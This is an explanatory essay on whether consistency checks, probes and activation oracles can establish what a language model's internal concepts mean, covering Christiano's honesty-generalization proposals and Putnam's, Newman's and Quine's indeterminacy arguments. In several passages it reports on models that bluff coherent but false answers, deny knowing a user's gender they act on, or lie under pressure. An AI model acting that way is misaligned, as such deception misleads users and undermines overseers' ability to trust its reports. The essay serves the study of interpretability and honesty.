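# Whether consistency checks alone can fix what an AI model's internal concepts mean

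## The problem of checking answers about something only the model understands

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. By the end of its training, it holds a great deal of information about the world and about language, stored as numbers that nobody can read directly. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what those numbers represent. This is easiest when people already know the facts, because they can ask the model whether a film review is favourable, or which pieces are on a game board, and compare its answer with the truth. It is much harder when the model has learned something that its overseers, the people who train it and check its behaviour, do not know. They can still notice that an answer is absurd, or that two answers contradict each other, and train the model to stop producing such answers. It is an open question whether enough of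 these checks would settle what the model's internal states mean. The question came up in 2021 in an exchange about translation, which is also the easiest example to start with.

### A language with no bilingual speakers

In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a model trained on separate English and Klingon texts, Klingon being an alien language from *Star Trek*. In his scenario, there are no dictionaries or paired sentences, and nobody speaks both languages. The trained model is fluent in each, so in some sense it has what a translator needs. The difficulty is getting it to translate, or at least to make an honest attempt at an explanation, for instance that a phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal, perhaps something like a frog.

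Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two of its outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If the outputs were English explanations of a Klingon sentence, a rater who knew no Klingon could judge which one reads better but not which one is right.

Debate, another proposal from alignment research, does not obviously help. Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that they will break their disagreement into smaller ones until the judge can settle one. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They can cite passages that use the word, but each passage is weak evidence, so the judge would have to average over many. To read any of them, the judge also needs to know what the words around "qapla" mean, which may be just as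 disputed. Christiano adds that a model might be right and still lose because it cannot cite all the evidence behind its answer, just as a good translator between Spanish and English cannot list all the documents that gave her her sense of a word.

The two candidate translations of "qapla" differ very little. Both mean a kind of success, and both would make sense in most sentences where the word appears. A reader who knows no Klingon could rule out "frog" by checking whether the translated sentences make sense, but would still be left with the other two.

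Christiano's proposal, which he called a vague hope, was to train a second model, a helper, to explain Klingon phrases to a person, who would use the explanations to guess the next word of a Klingon text. Training would favour helpers whose explanations led to correct guesses, and people would then use the helper to judge translations. A reader of the post pointed out that a wrong explanation can still lead to a correct guess. If the text is a list of fruit and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper can explain that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Christiano had already conceded that the scheme depends on sound prior assumptions about which helpers are likely, and that he had no credible way to supply them.

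Better-informed raters would help for a while, since most of the knowledge in a model like GPT in 2020 came from people. Christiano expected this to change once models generate their own knowledge by searching over plans or by writing code and learning what works. If such a model recommends a business plan based on an intuition, the user can either ignore it and fall behind competitors, or follow it and be able to judge the model only by results.

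### An experiment with French

The Klingon case makes a poor experiment because nobody could mark the answers. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed an experiment that people could run. Researchers would start with a model that has learned to predict both English and French, then fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task) to answer questions in English about French sentences. The questions would cover grammar, such as why a certain phrase would have been an error, the literal meanings of words, and tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad. The overseers would play the part of people who know no French. They could check answers about grammar with a textbook and definitions with a dictionary, but they could not check answers about tone.

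The model does have information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. What nobody knows in advance is whether, after learning to answer accurately in the two categories that the overseers can mark, it will also answer accurately in the one they cannot. Christiano laid the situation out as a grid:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the information to make predictions | yes | yes | yes |
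| Gives plausible answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives accurate answers | yes | yes | ? |

A "yes" marks something the overseers have trained for directly, and the question mark is the cell they cannot train for. The experiment measures whether training for the other cells also teaches the model that one. Unlike the Klingon overseers, the experimenters can check this, because they can have bilingual speakers grade the answers about tone after training.

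The first version of the grid had no middle row. Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail in that form, and he added the row because people can judge whether an answer is the kind they want even when they can't judge whether it is true. For example, a model asked whether the author of a French text is angry or sad might reply that "en colère" means "angry", which is a fact about French but doesn't answer the question. If it replies that the word "fin" suggests sadness more than anger, an overseer who doesn't know French can see that this is the right kind of answer and reward it. We can call this a *plausibility check*, meaning a human judgement that an answer is of the right kind and could be true, made without knowing whether it is true.

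Christiano then proposed adding *consistency checks*, which test whether several answers can be true together and don't require knowing which ones are true. Overseers could ask about the same French construction in several contexts and see whether the descriptions agree. They could also compare the tone that the model reports with the literal meaning of the sentence, and penalise a bad fit. That comparison relies on more than consistency, since the overseers know the literal meaning from their dictionary and have some idea of which tones go with which words. A set of answers is *coherent* if it passes every consistency check in use.

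He expected these checks to rule out models that are badly wrong about tone, leaving both those that tell the truth and those that have learned to bluff well. Because training also forces the model to be accurate on grammar and definitions, telling the truth everywhere might be the easiest thing left for it to learn. He was not confident of this, and put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. He also worried that French was too easy a test, since a model's training text contains plenty of honest answers to questions about French and hardly any convincing bluffs. A harder test would be to have a model that plays StarCraft explain the game without ever having read about it.

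The grid has so few columns on purpose. In the situation Christiano cared about, the columns would be questions that people answer quickly, questions that take careful thought, questions where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and questions that people never get right. A method that works there has to handle a few large jumps in difficulty, and thousands of similar examples from before a jump might not help much.

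### Activations, probes and reporters

In the French experiment, one network both holds the information and answers the questions. Researchers often separate these two functions, which makes it clearer what an answer is supposed to be about.

A language model splits its input into short pieces of text and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for each piece. These numbers are the model's *activations*. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed afterwards. An *internal representation* is a pattern in the activations that carries information the model uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One pattern appears especially when the input mentions or shows the Golden Gate Bridge, so it carries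 information about the bridge. When researchers amplify the pattern, the model keeps talking about the bridge, so the information evidently affects what the model does.

An *interpretation* is a mapping from a model's internal representations to human words or sentences for what they stand for. One entry might be "This pattern stands for the Golden Gate Bridge." That entry may not be quite correct because, as Chalmers notes, other bridges can also activate the pattern. The *intended interpretation* is the mapping in which every entry is correct. The problem is distinguishing it from other mappings that pass the same checks.

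Researchers commonly look for interpretations with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to read a piece of information from the activations. Chalmers describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a network that plays the board game Othello, to tell which squares held a black piece and which a white one. They also changed the activations, replacing the pattern for a black piece on a certain square with the pattern for a white one, and the network then made moves that suited a white piece there. To train the probes they needed *labelled examples*, questions paired with answers known to be correct. They could produce an unlimited number of these because anyone can check the answers by looking at the board. Chalmers points out that in realistic cases the truth is much harder to find.

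A *reporter* is more ambitious than a probe because it learns to answer human questions from another model's internal representations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built systems of this kind in *Activation Oracles*. Their oracle is a language model that receives a question in English, together with activations from the model under study, and replies in English. The researchers add those activations to the oracle's own at marked places in the prompt. They trained the oracle on about a million examples for which they had the right answers. Some examples asked about the instructions the other model had been given, some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and some asked for the text just before or after the point where the activations came from.

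The researchers then tested the oracle on questions unlike those in its training. One test used 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. This suggests that training on labelled examples helps somewhat with unfamiliar questions, though both figures are low, and the researchers could compute them only because they knew the secret words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on the kind of activations an oracle is meant to read can give it blind spots for particular concepts.

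A newer method does without labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the score measures how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original, and the descriptions become more informative as the score improves. A good score does not guarantee that the words carry their ordinary English meaning, because it requires only that the second model can work back from them. This difficulty shows in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later test of the method, which calls a description "implausible" rather than false if it says that a baking recipe is about dogs.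 The testers cannot rule out that the description is correct about something in the model's computation.

### Three different questions

Suppose the Klingon model explains "qapla" as "minor success". Someone might object in three ways. She might deny that patterns inside a network mean anything. She might accept that they do, but ask whether the pattern behind "qapla" means a great success or a minor one. Or she might be sure that it means a great success, and object that the model's answer fails to report this. These objections are easy to confuse, but different evidence is relevant to each.

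Whether a model's states mean anything is partly a dispute about minds. Some philosophers argue that AI systems have no beliefs because they lack consciousness or understanding. Chalmers thinks interpretability can avoid much of this dispute by using a less demanding notion than belief. For example, a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, but few people would conclude that it has a mind.

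What the states mean is a separate problem. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl, but nothing else specific to him, could work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Chalmers treats AI interpretability as a version of the same task, starting from facts about the network's computation instead of facts about Karl's body. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists "what determines the content of a model's representations?" as an open question in the field, and lists the nature of lying and deception separately.

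Whether a model's answers report its states is a question about honesty. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and an honest model as one whose text is truthful to the best of its knowledge. In practice, a model's answers can contradict what it knows. Karvonen and colleagues' test cases include models that adapt their replies to the user's gender but deny knowing it when asked.

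The argument over consistency checks is about what a model's internal states mean, but whether they mean anything also matters, because a theory of what gives a state meaning also limits which meaning it can have. If a pattern stands for whatever regularly sets it off, for example, an interpreter has to look at causes as well as answers. Honesty matters because an overseer has mostly answers to go on. One model might truthfully say that its pattern stands for a minor success. Another model, whose pattern stands for a great success, could give the same answer because it has learned to say what a human observer would conclude.

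In the comments under his 2021 post, Christiano wrote that coherence conditions, combined with other knowledge about language, would probably determine the meaning unambiguously. The commenter he was answering replied that, in that case, the other knowledge seemed to determine basically all of the meaning, and it was unclear what the coherence conditions added.

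## How much a set of consistency checks rules out

The commenter asked what coherence conditions add if the model already knows syntax, and other knowledge about language settles the meaning. In a small enough case, one can find out by listing every possible set of answers, applying the checks, and counting the sets that pass. The result depends on which of several kinds of checks the overseers use.

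### What each kind of check compares

Suppose the model from the French experiment has read a letter that its overseers cannot read. The overseers ask it whether each of three sentences is true: "The writer is angry," "The writer is tired," and "The writer is joking."

Plausibility checks assess each answer on its own. They rule out the definition of a French noun as a reply to "Is she angry?", but they accept both "yes" and "no", so most yes-or-no questions still have two acceptable answers.

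Checks for *logical coherence* compare answers with one another. Under the negation rule, exactly one of "She is angry" and "She is not angry" is true. Under the conjunction rule, "She is angry and tired" is true exactly when both parts are true. Under modus ponens, if "She is angry" and "If she is angry, she is tired" are both true, then "She is tired" is true.

Kaarel Hänni, writing on behalf of a team of alignment researchers, defines coherence in a way that covers all such rules. A set of true-or-false answers to every sentence in a language is coherent if there is a possible situation in which exactly the sentences marked "true" are true. This holds exactly when the answers obey the negation rule, obey every rule of inference, and mark the axioms as true. Overseers can test these conditions mechanically on any finite batch of answers. But they cannot in general establish that further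 inference from the batch would never produce a contradiction, because no procedure can decide that for rich enough languages.

A model may also give probabilities instead of plain answers, such as 0.7 for "She is angry." *Probabilistic coherence* requires that there be some way to assign weights to the possible situations, adding up to 1, so that the probability of every sentence equals the total weight of the situations in which it is true. So "She is not angry" must get 0.3, and the probabilities of "She is angry and tired" and "She is angry and not tired" must add up to 0.7. If every probability is 0 or 1, probabilistic coherence is the same as logical coherence.

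Finally, overseers can check for *agreement across questions and contexts* by asking the same thing in different words or circumstances. Anthropic uses this kind of check to build a dataset of lies. The researchers ask a model a question neutrally and record its answer as its belief. They then ask again under pressure, for instance with a threat or a roleplay, and see whether the new answer contradicts the old one. They can also compare the statement with the truth, which the overseers of the French letter cannot do. Without that comparison, overseers who find a contradiction know only that at least one answer is wrong, and a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes.

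### Searching a model for something that fits

These checks apply to a model's answers, but researchers can apply the same rules to its activations. Hänni proposes writing down the relations that a concept, such as truth, should satisfy, then searching the model for a *feature* that satisfies them. A feature is a quantity that researchers can read off the activations with a simple calculation. The proposal extends an earlier method, contrast-consistent search, which mainly uses the negation rule to look for truth.

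To automate the search, researchers turn each relation into a penalty. Modus ponens, for example, implies that "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" cannot all be true. If a feature gives each sentence a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), the smallest of those three values should be 0, and the penalty grows as that smallest value rises above 0. The computer searches for the feature with the lowest total penalty over many sentences. The researchers then ask whether another feature, at least as natural for the model, could score just as well. If so, they add a relation that the other feature would violate.

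Consistency checks can be used without knowing the right answers. Suppose a model assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number for how desirable it is. If nobody knows these numbers, researchers have no labelled examples for training an ordinary probe, but they can still look for a feature that behaves as utilities should. Any labelled examples they do have can be added as further relations, for example, that the value for a particular sentence must be 1. Hänni compares the search without labels to the coherence theory of truth, on which a belief is true if it fits with the others. Adding labels brings in the correspondence theory, on which a belief is true if it matches the facts.

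Hänni traces the approach to *Ramsification*, a technique named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey for giving meaning to the new terms in a theory. Hänni's example is a toy theory which says that electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Someone who has never heard of electrons or charge can replace both words with blanks and look for whatever makes the three sentences as true as possible. The words "tickle" and "lightning" keep their ordinary meanings, and many more things would fit if they were blanks too.

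Even with those words fixed, Hänni sees two problems. It is unclear which candidate meanings the search may choose from, and some convoluted meaning will probably fit the theory very well without being what anyone meant by "electron". He suggests that restricting the search to features a trained network has learned might help with both. Such features have been useful for some task, so a fair share of them should be reasonable concepts. This assumption about what networks learn rules out some candidate meanings that the relations alone do not.

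Hänni's own example of utility shows that many different quantities can pass the same check. The utility of a gamble should equal the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between a holiday in Rome, which costs £800 and lasts four days, and one in Oslo, which costs £500 and lasts seven. A coin toss between them has an expected price of £650 and an expected length of five and a half days. Price and length both satisfy the relation, and so would rainfall. Hänni warns that the expectation of any random variable, meaning any number that depends on the outcome, passes the test. Looking instead for preferences that obey the standard axioms of rational choice has the same problem, because ranking gambles by expected rainfall obeys those axioms too. He suggests that prompting or further training might make the model's preferences easier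 to distinguish from the other quantities it tracks, but this would help by changing the model, and the relations would remain as permissive as before.

A search that uses too few relations may find the wrong thing, but adding more can also cause problems. Each relation assumes something about how the model works internally, and if an assumption is wrong, the model may contain nothing that fits. Hänni concludes that the method can work only if the concept is roughly the most natural thing in the model that satisfies the relations. His team had not yet run the new experiments he proposed.

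### Three sentences about a letter

In the example of the overseers and their letter, each of the three sentences is true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 possible situations, ranging from one in which the writer is angry, tired and joking to one in which she is none of these. The overseers can also ask about longer sentences, such as "She is angry or she is not joking." Sentences that are true in exactly the same situations are logically equivalent and can count as one. Since a sentence can be true or false in each of the eight situations, there are 2⁸ = 256 distinct sentences.

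There are 2²⁵⁶ ways for a model to mark the 256 sentences true or false, a number with 78 digits. The negation rule requires a sentence and its negation to get opposite marks, so only 128 of the marks can be chosen independently, which leaves 2¹²⁸ ways. Adding the conjunction rule reduces this to 8.

Despite this enormous reduction, the overseers have learned nothing about the letter, because the eight surviving sets of answers correspond to the eight situations they started with, and the writer is angry in four of them. They also learn nothing about the letter if the model gives coherent probabilities instead. The weights of the eight situations then determine all 256 probabilities, and because the weights add up to 1, seven of them determine the eighth. The model can still choose those seven freely, as long as none is negative and their sum is at most 1.

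Suppose a French speaker tells the overseers that the writer is angry, and later answers the other two questions. The table shows which possibilities remain after each answer.

| Answers known for certain | Coherent sets of true/false answers | Free numbers in the probabilities | Sentences with only one possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Angry | 4 | 3 | 32 |
| Angry, tired | 2 | 1 | 128 |
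| Angry, tired, joking | 1 | 0 | 256 |

The 2 sentences in the top row are the one that is true in every situation and the one that is false in every situation. After the first answer, four situations remain. A sentence then has only one possible answer if it is true in all four, as 16 sentences are, or false in all four, as another 16 are.

Three known answers settle all 256 sentences with the checks, but only three sentences without them. This is at least part of a reply to the commenter. The checks let us derive more answers from ones we got elsewhere, but they don't reduce the number of independent facts that someone has to supply. With 20 independent sentences instead of three, there would be 1,048,576 coherent sets of answers, and it would take 20 known answers to narrow them to one.

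Christiano replied that a model might know a lot about tone without knowing what people are asking for when they ask about it. From the checks, it would learn what kinds of sentences people want and how the concepts of tone should relate to one another. The commenter agreed that training on checks could supply this information. So the two were closer on this point than the original objection suggests, although a model could understand a question and still not answer it truthfully.

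### Answers that follow from other answers

The bottom row of the table is a case of a more general argument Christiano made in the same exchange. He was comparing consistency checks with *amplification*, a method in which a system answers a hard question by combining its answers to easier ones. If the easier answers are correct and completely determine the hard one, then a hard answer that is consistent with them must also be correct. For example, anyone who knows that the writer is angry and that she is tired can check "She is angry and tired" this way.

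The commenter accepted the logic but thought it would rarely apply. People would have to know the rule that takes them from the easier answers to the harder one, and the easier answers usually leave several possibilities open. There are also endless other questions they could have asked. An overseer with a dictionary, for example, may establish that a French sentence literally means "Well done" but not whether its tone is sincere or sarcastic, because both readings are consistent with the dictionary.

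Christiano pointed out that training for consistency could change a correct easy answer to match a mistaken hard one. This is a disadvantage compared with amplification, where training adjusts the hard answer to fit the easier ones. He was not sure how much this mattered. It matters less where overseers can mark the easier answers themselves, as they can for grammar and definitions, because training then penalises any change that makes those answers worse.

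### Reading every answer backwards

So far, the overseers have known what all the sentences mean, but someone interpreting activations may know much less. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that takes one value for true sentences and another for false ones, but she does not know which value is which. If she guesses wrong, she will mistake every true sentence for a false one and vice versa.

The negation rule cannot reveal the mistake, because "She is angry" and "She is not angry" still get opposite answers. Hänni notes that the rule allows any change to the values that is symmetrical around one half. If 0.7 becomes 0.9, for example, then 0.3 must become 0.1. Swapping 0 and 1 is an extreme case. For features meant to predict the result of a game, he suggests collecting positions that the feature gives about the same value and checking whether the average result matches that value. This would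 expose a reversed scale, but only because the researcher can see the results.

Modus ponens does not reveal the mistake either. On the backwards reading, "She is angry" comes out true only when she is not angry. But in standard logic, "If she is angry, she is tired" is true whenever she is not angry, so in those cases it comes out false on the backwards reading. The two premises therefore never come out true together, and the backwards reading never violates the rule.

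The conjunction rule does better. The first three columns below give the correct answers, and the last three give the same answers reversed.

| Angry | Tired | Angry and tired | Angry (reversed) | Tired (reversed) | Angry and tired (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | true |
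| false | false | false | true | true | true |

In the two middle rows, the reversed answers make "She is angry and tired" true even though one of its parts is false. A researcher who knows what "and" means can see that something is wrong. But the last three columns would be correct if "and" meant "or". A researcher who is also unsure what "and" means can reverse the answers, swap the meanings of "and" and "or", and find no violation of either rule.

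She could instead require that the axioms of logic come out true. Reversing the answers makes "She is angry or she is not angry" false, which would reveal the mistake. Again, this works only if she knows what "or" means. It also requires her to know the correct answers to a few sentences in advance, though these are truths of logic rather than facts about the letter.

When the questions are in English, we can reasonably assume that people know what "and" means, but they may not know how the model interprets a sentence. Hänni gives the example of a sentence supposing that France currently has a bald king, followed by one stating that this king has no hair. A model might treat the pair as a conditional, as two claims joined together, or as a single claim made under a supposition, and a different rule applies in each case. He suggests testing only carefully chosen sentences, such as combinations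 of claims that a famous building's height lies between two numbers.

The commenter expected internal representations to be harder than French for much the same reason. An English speaker can rely on French's familiar grammar and shared Latin roots, and can write down at least some rules. Nobody has comparable intuitions about lists of activations passed between networks, so it is harder to come up with checks. Christiano said he was about as optimistic about internal representations as about French, though he expected them to bring other difficulties unrelated to generalization.

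### Isolated points

Christiano pictured all the possible ways of answering questions as a huge space in which honesty is a single point. Finding that point directly would be very hard, but each consistency check removes more of the space, and he thought strict enough checks might leave only a set of isolated points. Training would then have to reach the honest one, which might be the easiest to learn. He admitted that this picture was too optimistic if taken literally, and that the set of points could still be quite large.

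The commenter doubted that the checks would leave only isolated points. They might shrink the space, but honesty would remain "woefully underdefined", because the checks would pass a completely honest model, a coherent model that is often wrong, and everything in between. Christiano asked what a coherent but often inaccurate model would be like. He argued that it would have to do a great deal of work, and understand what the terms mean to people, to keep its answers coherent.

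With true-or-false answers, the example of the letter supports Christiano. Any two of the eight coherent sets of answers disagree on exactly 128 of the 256 sentences. A model that is wrong only about the writer's anger must therefore answer half of the sentences wrongly. Otherwise, its answers would be inconsistent and an overseer could catch it.

If the model reports probabilities, the coherent answers are no longer isolated points. The model could give a probability of 0.9 to the true situation and 0.1 to a false one, or 0.8 and 0.2, and so on until the false one has all the probability. All of these answers are coherent, so there is a continuous path from the truth to any of the seven alternatives, which is very close to what the commenter described. Overseers could bring back the isolated points by insisting on confident answers, but a model that is unsure whether the writer is angry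 would then have to pretend to be sure. Even with confident answers, a model that reports many independent facts can get any number of them wrong and remain coherent.

The logic doesn't favour the true situation over the other seven, so any reason to expect honesty has to come from how models learn. Christiano likewise relied on generalization for the bias towards truth, and on the checks to reduce the number of alternatives. He thought honest translation had an advantage because it always follows the same rule of stating in human terms what the model represents. He considered GPT-3's training on ordinary text fairly likely to provide enough of a bias towards truth, but was more sceptical about other domains.

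The commenter thought that honesty might generalize somewhat better in translation than elsewhere, but probably not completely. When researchers had trained models to be plausible, the outputs became plausible but were not always correct. More such training might only make the remaining errors harder to find. Christiano objected that these were not real tests of coherence, since nobody had, for instance, asked a model several questions about the same text and compared its answers. The commenter conceded that nobody had "really tried", but still took the many failures as evidence against the idea.

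Christiano's rough estimate was a 50% chance of a strong positive result in the French experiment, while the commenter's was a more than 80% chance of a negative one. Some of that gap may come from different standards. The commenter expected the model to do well enough on tone to impress many people, but would count the result as negative if the model gave plausible but wrong answers more often than one trained directly on tone.

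They also disagreed about whether the two parts of the scheme could work separately. Christiano thought that if the combination worked, it was more likely than not that either generalization or the checks alone would have been enough. The commenter gave the checks less than a 1% chance of working without generalization, and thought the chance of generalization working without the checks was far below 50%.

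An actual result might not settle the matter. Another comment under the post described two hypothetical versions of the model, one trained on correct answers about tone and the other only on coherence. Both are incoherent 10% of the time. The first also gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and the second does so 17% of the time. It would be unclear what to conclude, because correct answers also teach a model new facts about tone and about what the question means. Christiano said he would tentatively count this as a negative result. He would also want to look at the questions that only the model trained on correct answers got right, to see whether the other model had learned the wrong thing or had reasonably misunderstood them.

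## The permutation argument: different interpretations that make the same sentences true

In the letter example, a researcher who read every answer backwards could hide her mistake by also swapping the meanings of "and" and "or", because the two changes cancelled out. The same trick works with names and descriptions, even when everyone agrees on the logical words. If we change what the names refer to and make a matching change to what the descriptions apply to, every true sentence stays true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in *Realism and Reason* (1977) to argue that even if a set of sentences passes every test we can put to it, that does not settle what its words refer to. If he was right, a reporter could pass every consistency check while its words referred to the wrong things inside the network.

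### Three sprinters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* illustrates the trick with three sentences about sprinters: "Bolt is Jamaican", "Powell is Jamaican", and "Gatlin is not Jamaican". A four-year-old hears these sentences and mixes up the names. She also thinks "is Jamaican" describes whoever is in the outside or middle lane, and those runners are currently Gatlin and Bolt.

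| Expression | What it stands for | What the child thinks it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "is Jamaican" | Bolt and Powell | Gatlin and Bolt |

As she understands it, "Bolt is Jamaican" means that Gatlin is in one of those two lanes, which is true. The other two sentences are also true as she understands them, so an adult who asked her about all three would not notice anything wrong.

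To state this generally, we need a few terms from logic. An interpretation of a language specifies a *domain*, the set of things that the sentences are about. It assigns each name a thing in the domain. It assigns each *predicate*, such as "is Jamaican", an *extension*, the set of things that the predicate applies to. The extension of a predicate that relates two things, such as "is faster than", is a set of ordered pairs.

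A *permutation* of the domain is a one-to-one rearrangement. It sends each thing x to a thing π(x) in the domain, never sends two things to the same place, and leaves no place empty. Given an interpretation I and a permutation π, we can define a new interpretation I*:

- For every name a, I*(a) = π(I(a)).
- For every one-place predicate F, I*(F) is the set of all π(x) where x is in I(F).
- For every two-place predicate R, I*(R) is the set of all pairs (π(x), π(y)) where (x, y) is in I(R).

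Every sentence has the same truth value under I* as under I. The sentence "a is F" is true under I* exactly when π(I(a)) is in I*(F). Since π never sends two things to the same place, this happens exactly when I(a) is in I(F), which makes the sentence true under I. The same reasoning covers sentences about relations and sentences such as "a is identical to b". Adding "not", "and" or "or" makes no difference, because the truth of the longer sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. "Everything is F" also keeps its truth value, because π rearranges the domain without adding or removing anything, so F applies to the whole domain under I* exactly when it does under I.

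With only three sprinters, there are 27 ways to assign the three names and 8 possible extensions for "is Jamaican", which makes 216 interpretations. Of these, 18 make the three sentences true. Some of the 18 give two names to the same man, and we can exclude those by adding that Bolt, Powell and Gatlin are three different people. That leaves 6 interpretations, one for each way of rearranging the three men. No further sentence in this vocabulary can reduce the number, because every such sentence has the same truth value in all six.

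The domain does not have to contain sprinters. If "Bolt" refers to the number 3, "Gatlin" to 4 and "Powell" to 5, and "is Jamaican" applies to odd numbers, the three sentences are all still true.

### Putnam's premises

Putnam was arguing against *metaphysical realism*, which he took to imply that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out the logical steps of his argument.

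1. Suppose we have an ideal theory. It is consistent, complete and elegant, and it predicts every observation correctly. We leave open only whether it is true.
2. The world contains infinitely many things, and according to the theory it does.
3. If the theory is consistent, it has a *model*, which is a domain together with an interpretation that makes all its sentences true. Kurt Gödel proved this in 1930 for first-order logic, the logic of names, predicates, "all" and "some". The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem then gives us a model of every infinite size, including the size of the world.
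4. We can pair the things in the model with the things in the world, one to one, and carry the interpretation over. The theory's words now refer to things in the world, and all its sentences are true.
5. This interpretation meets every constraint on what our words refer to. It agrees with observation, since "There is a cow in front of me" comes out true whenever there seems to be a cow. It also agrees with theory, since it makes the whole theory true.
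6. Nothing therefore singles out another interpretation as the intended one, and it makes no sense to suppose that the ideal theory is false.

The third and fourth steps are mathematics. Most of the controversy is about the fifth, because Putnam may have left out some constraints on reference.

Putnam did not think "cat" could refer to just anything. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* gives the example of an interpretation on which "cat" applies to cherries, and explains that Putnam regarded such wild indeterminacy as an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism. He later changed his mind about realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quotes him accepting in 2015 that an ideal theory might be false and that "Realism and Reason" was wrong. One can reject his earlier conclusion about realism and still ask what fixes reference,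 which is the part of the argument that matters for interpreting a network.

The checks described earlier are close to what Putnam called theoretical constraints. The philosopher Jody Azzouni explains that these are usually sentences whose truth values we hold fixed, and that by themselves they do little to determine what the words refer to. Labelled examples fix more truth values, but a permutation preserves those too.

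Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out that the argument needs much less than an ideal theory, because almost any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, as long as the world contains enough things. This makes coherence look even weaker than it did in the letter example. Suppose a model wrongly reports that the writer is angry, and all its other answers fit that report. If we may choose what the model's words mean, we can interpret "angry" as "calm", which makes the report true.

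Lewis thought Putnam had taken a sensible account of how new words get their meanings and applied it too broadly. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, or introduce "Jack" and "Jill" together for a couple who committed them jointly. This works because the rest of his vocabulary already has a meaning. If every word in the language has to get its meaning this way at once, there is no older vocabulary to rely on, and the requirement that the whole theory be true is too easy to satisfy. Hänni's toy theory of electrons kept the ordinary meanings of "tickle" and "lightning" for the same reason.

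### Newman and Quine

Almost fifty years before Putnam, the mathematician Max Newman found a similar problem in Bertrand Russell's work. Russell held that we know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive, meaning the pattern of relations among them. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman objected that this would mean knowing almost nothing about them.

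He defined sameness of structure by a one-to-one matching. Suppose that in a group of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. If we draw a dot for each person and join the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

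Now suppose we are told only that four spoons stand in some relation with this structure. We learn nothing new about the spoons, because we can arrange the names of any four things in a circle and define a relation that holds only between neighbours. In general, any collection with the right number of things has a relation with the structure we want. Newman concluded that if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains.

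Russell might have replied that such relations are artificial and that he meant real ones. Newman answered this objection with an example of four things named a, α, β and γ, and the relation of having names from different alphabets. This relation links a to each of the other three, and it isn't just a list of pairs. It is trivial, but excluding it would require a way to tell important relations from trivial ones. Newman saw no way to do this when all we know about the relations is which things they connect.

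In 1960, W. V. O. Quine argued for the *indeterminacy of translation* by imagining a linguist visiting people whose language nobody has translated. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "gavagai" might instead mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since all three are present on the same occasions. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that wouldn't settle the question, because she would first have to work out which of their words mean "the same", and someone who thinks "gavagai" means a rabbit part can translate those words as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

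He also held that no further fact makes one manual the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) quotes his view that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what we can gather from people's behaviour in observable circumstances. Many linguists and philosophers reject this because they think understanding a word consists partly of what happens in the speaker's head.

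The three arguments differ in what they hold fixed.

| | What stays fixed | What remains open | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | The truth value of every sentence | What each word refers to | A proof, and the premise that nothing else fixes reference |
| Newman | A pattern of relations and the number of things | Which relations form the pattern | A proof, if any set of pairs counts as a relation |
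| Quine | How speakers are disposed to behave | Which translation of their language is right | Examples, and the premise that meaning is fully public |

Putnam's alternative interpretations can make the same word refer to things as different as cats and cherries. Quine's have to fit the occasions on which people speak, so in his famous example they all involve rabbits. They would also cause less trouble in practice, since a farmer told that there are undetached rabbit parts in the cabbages would do the same thing as one told that there is a rabbit.

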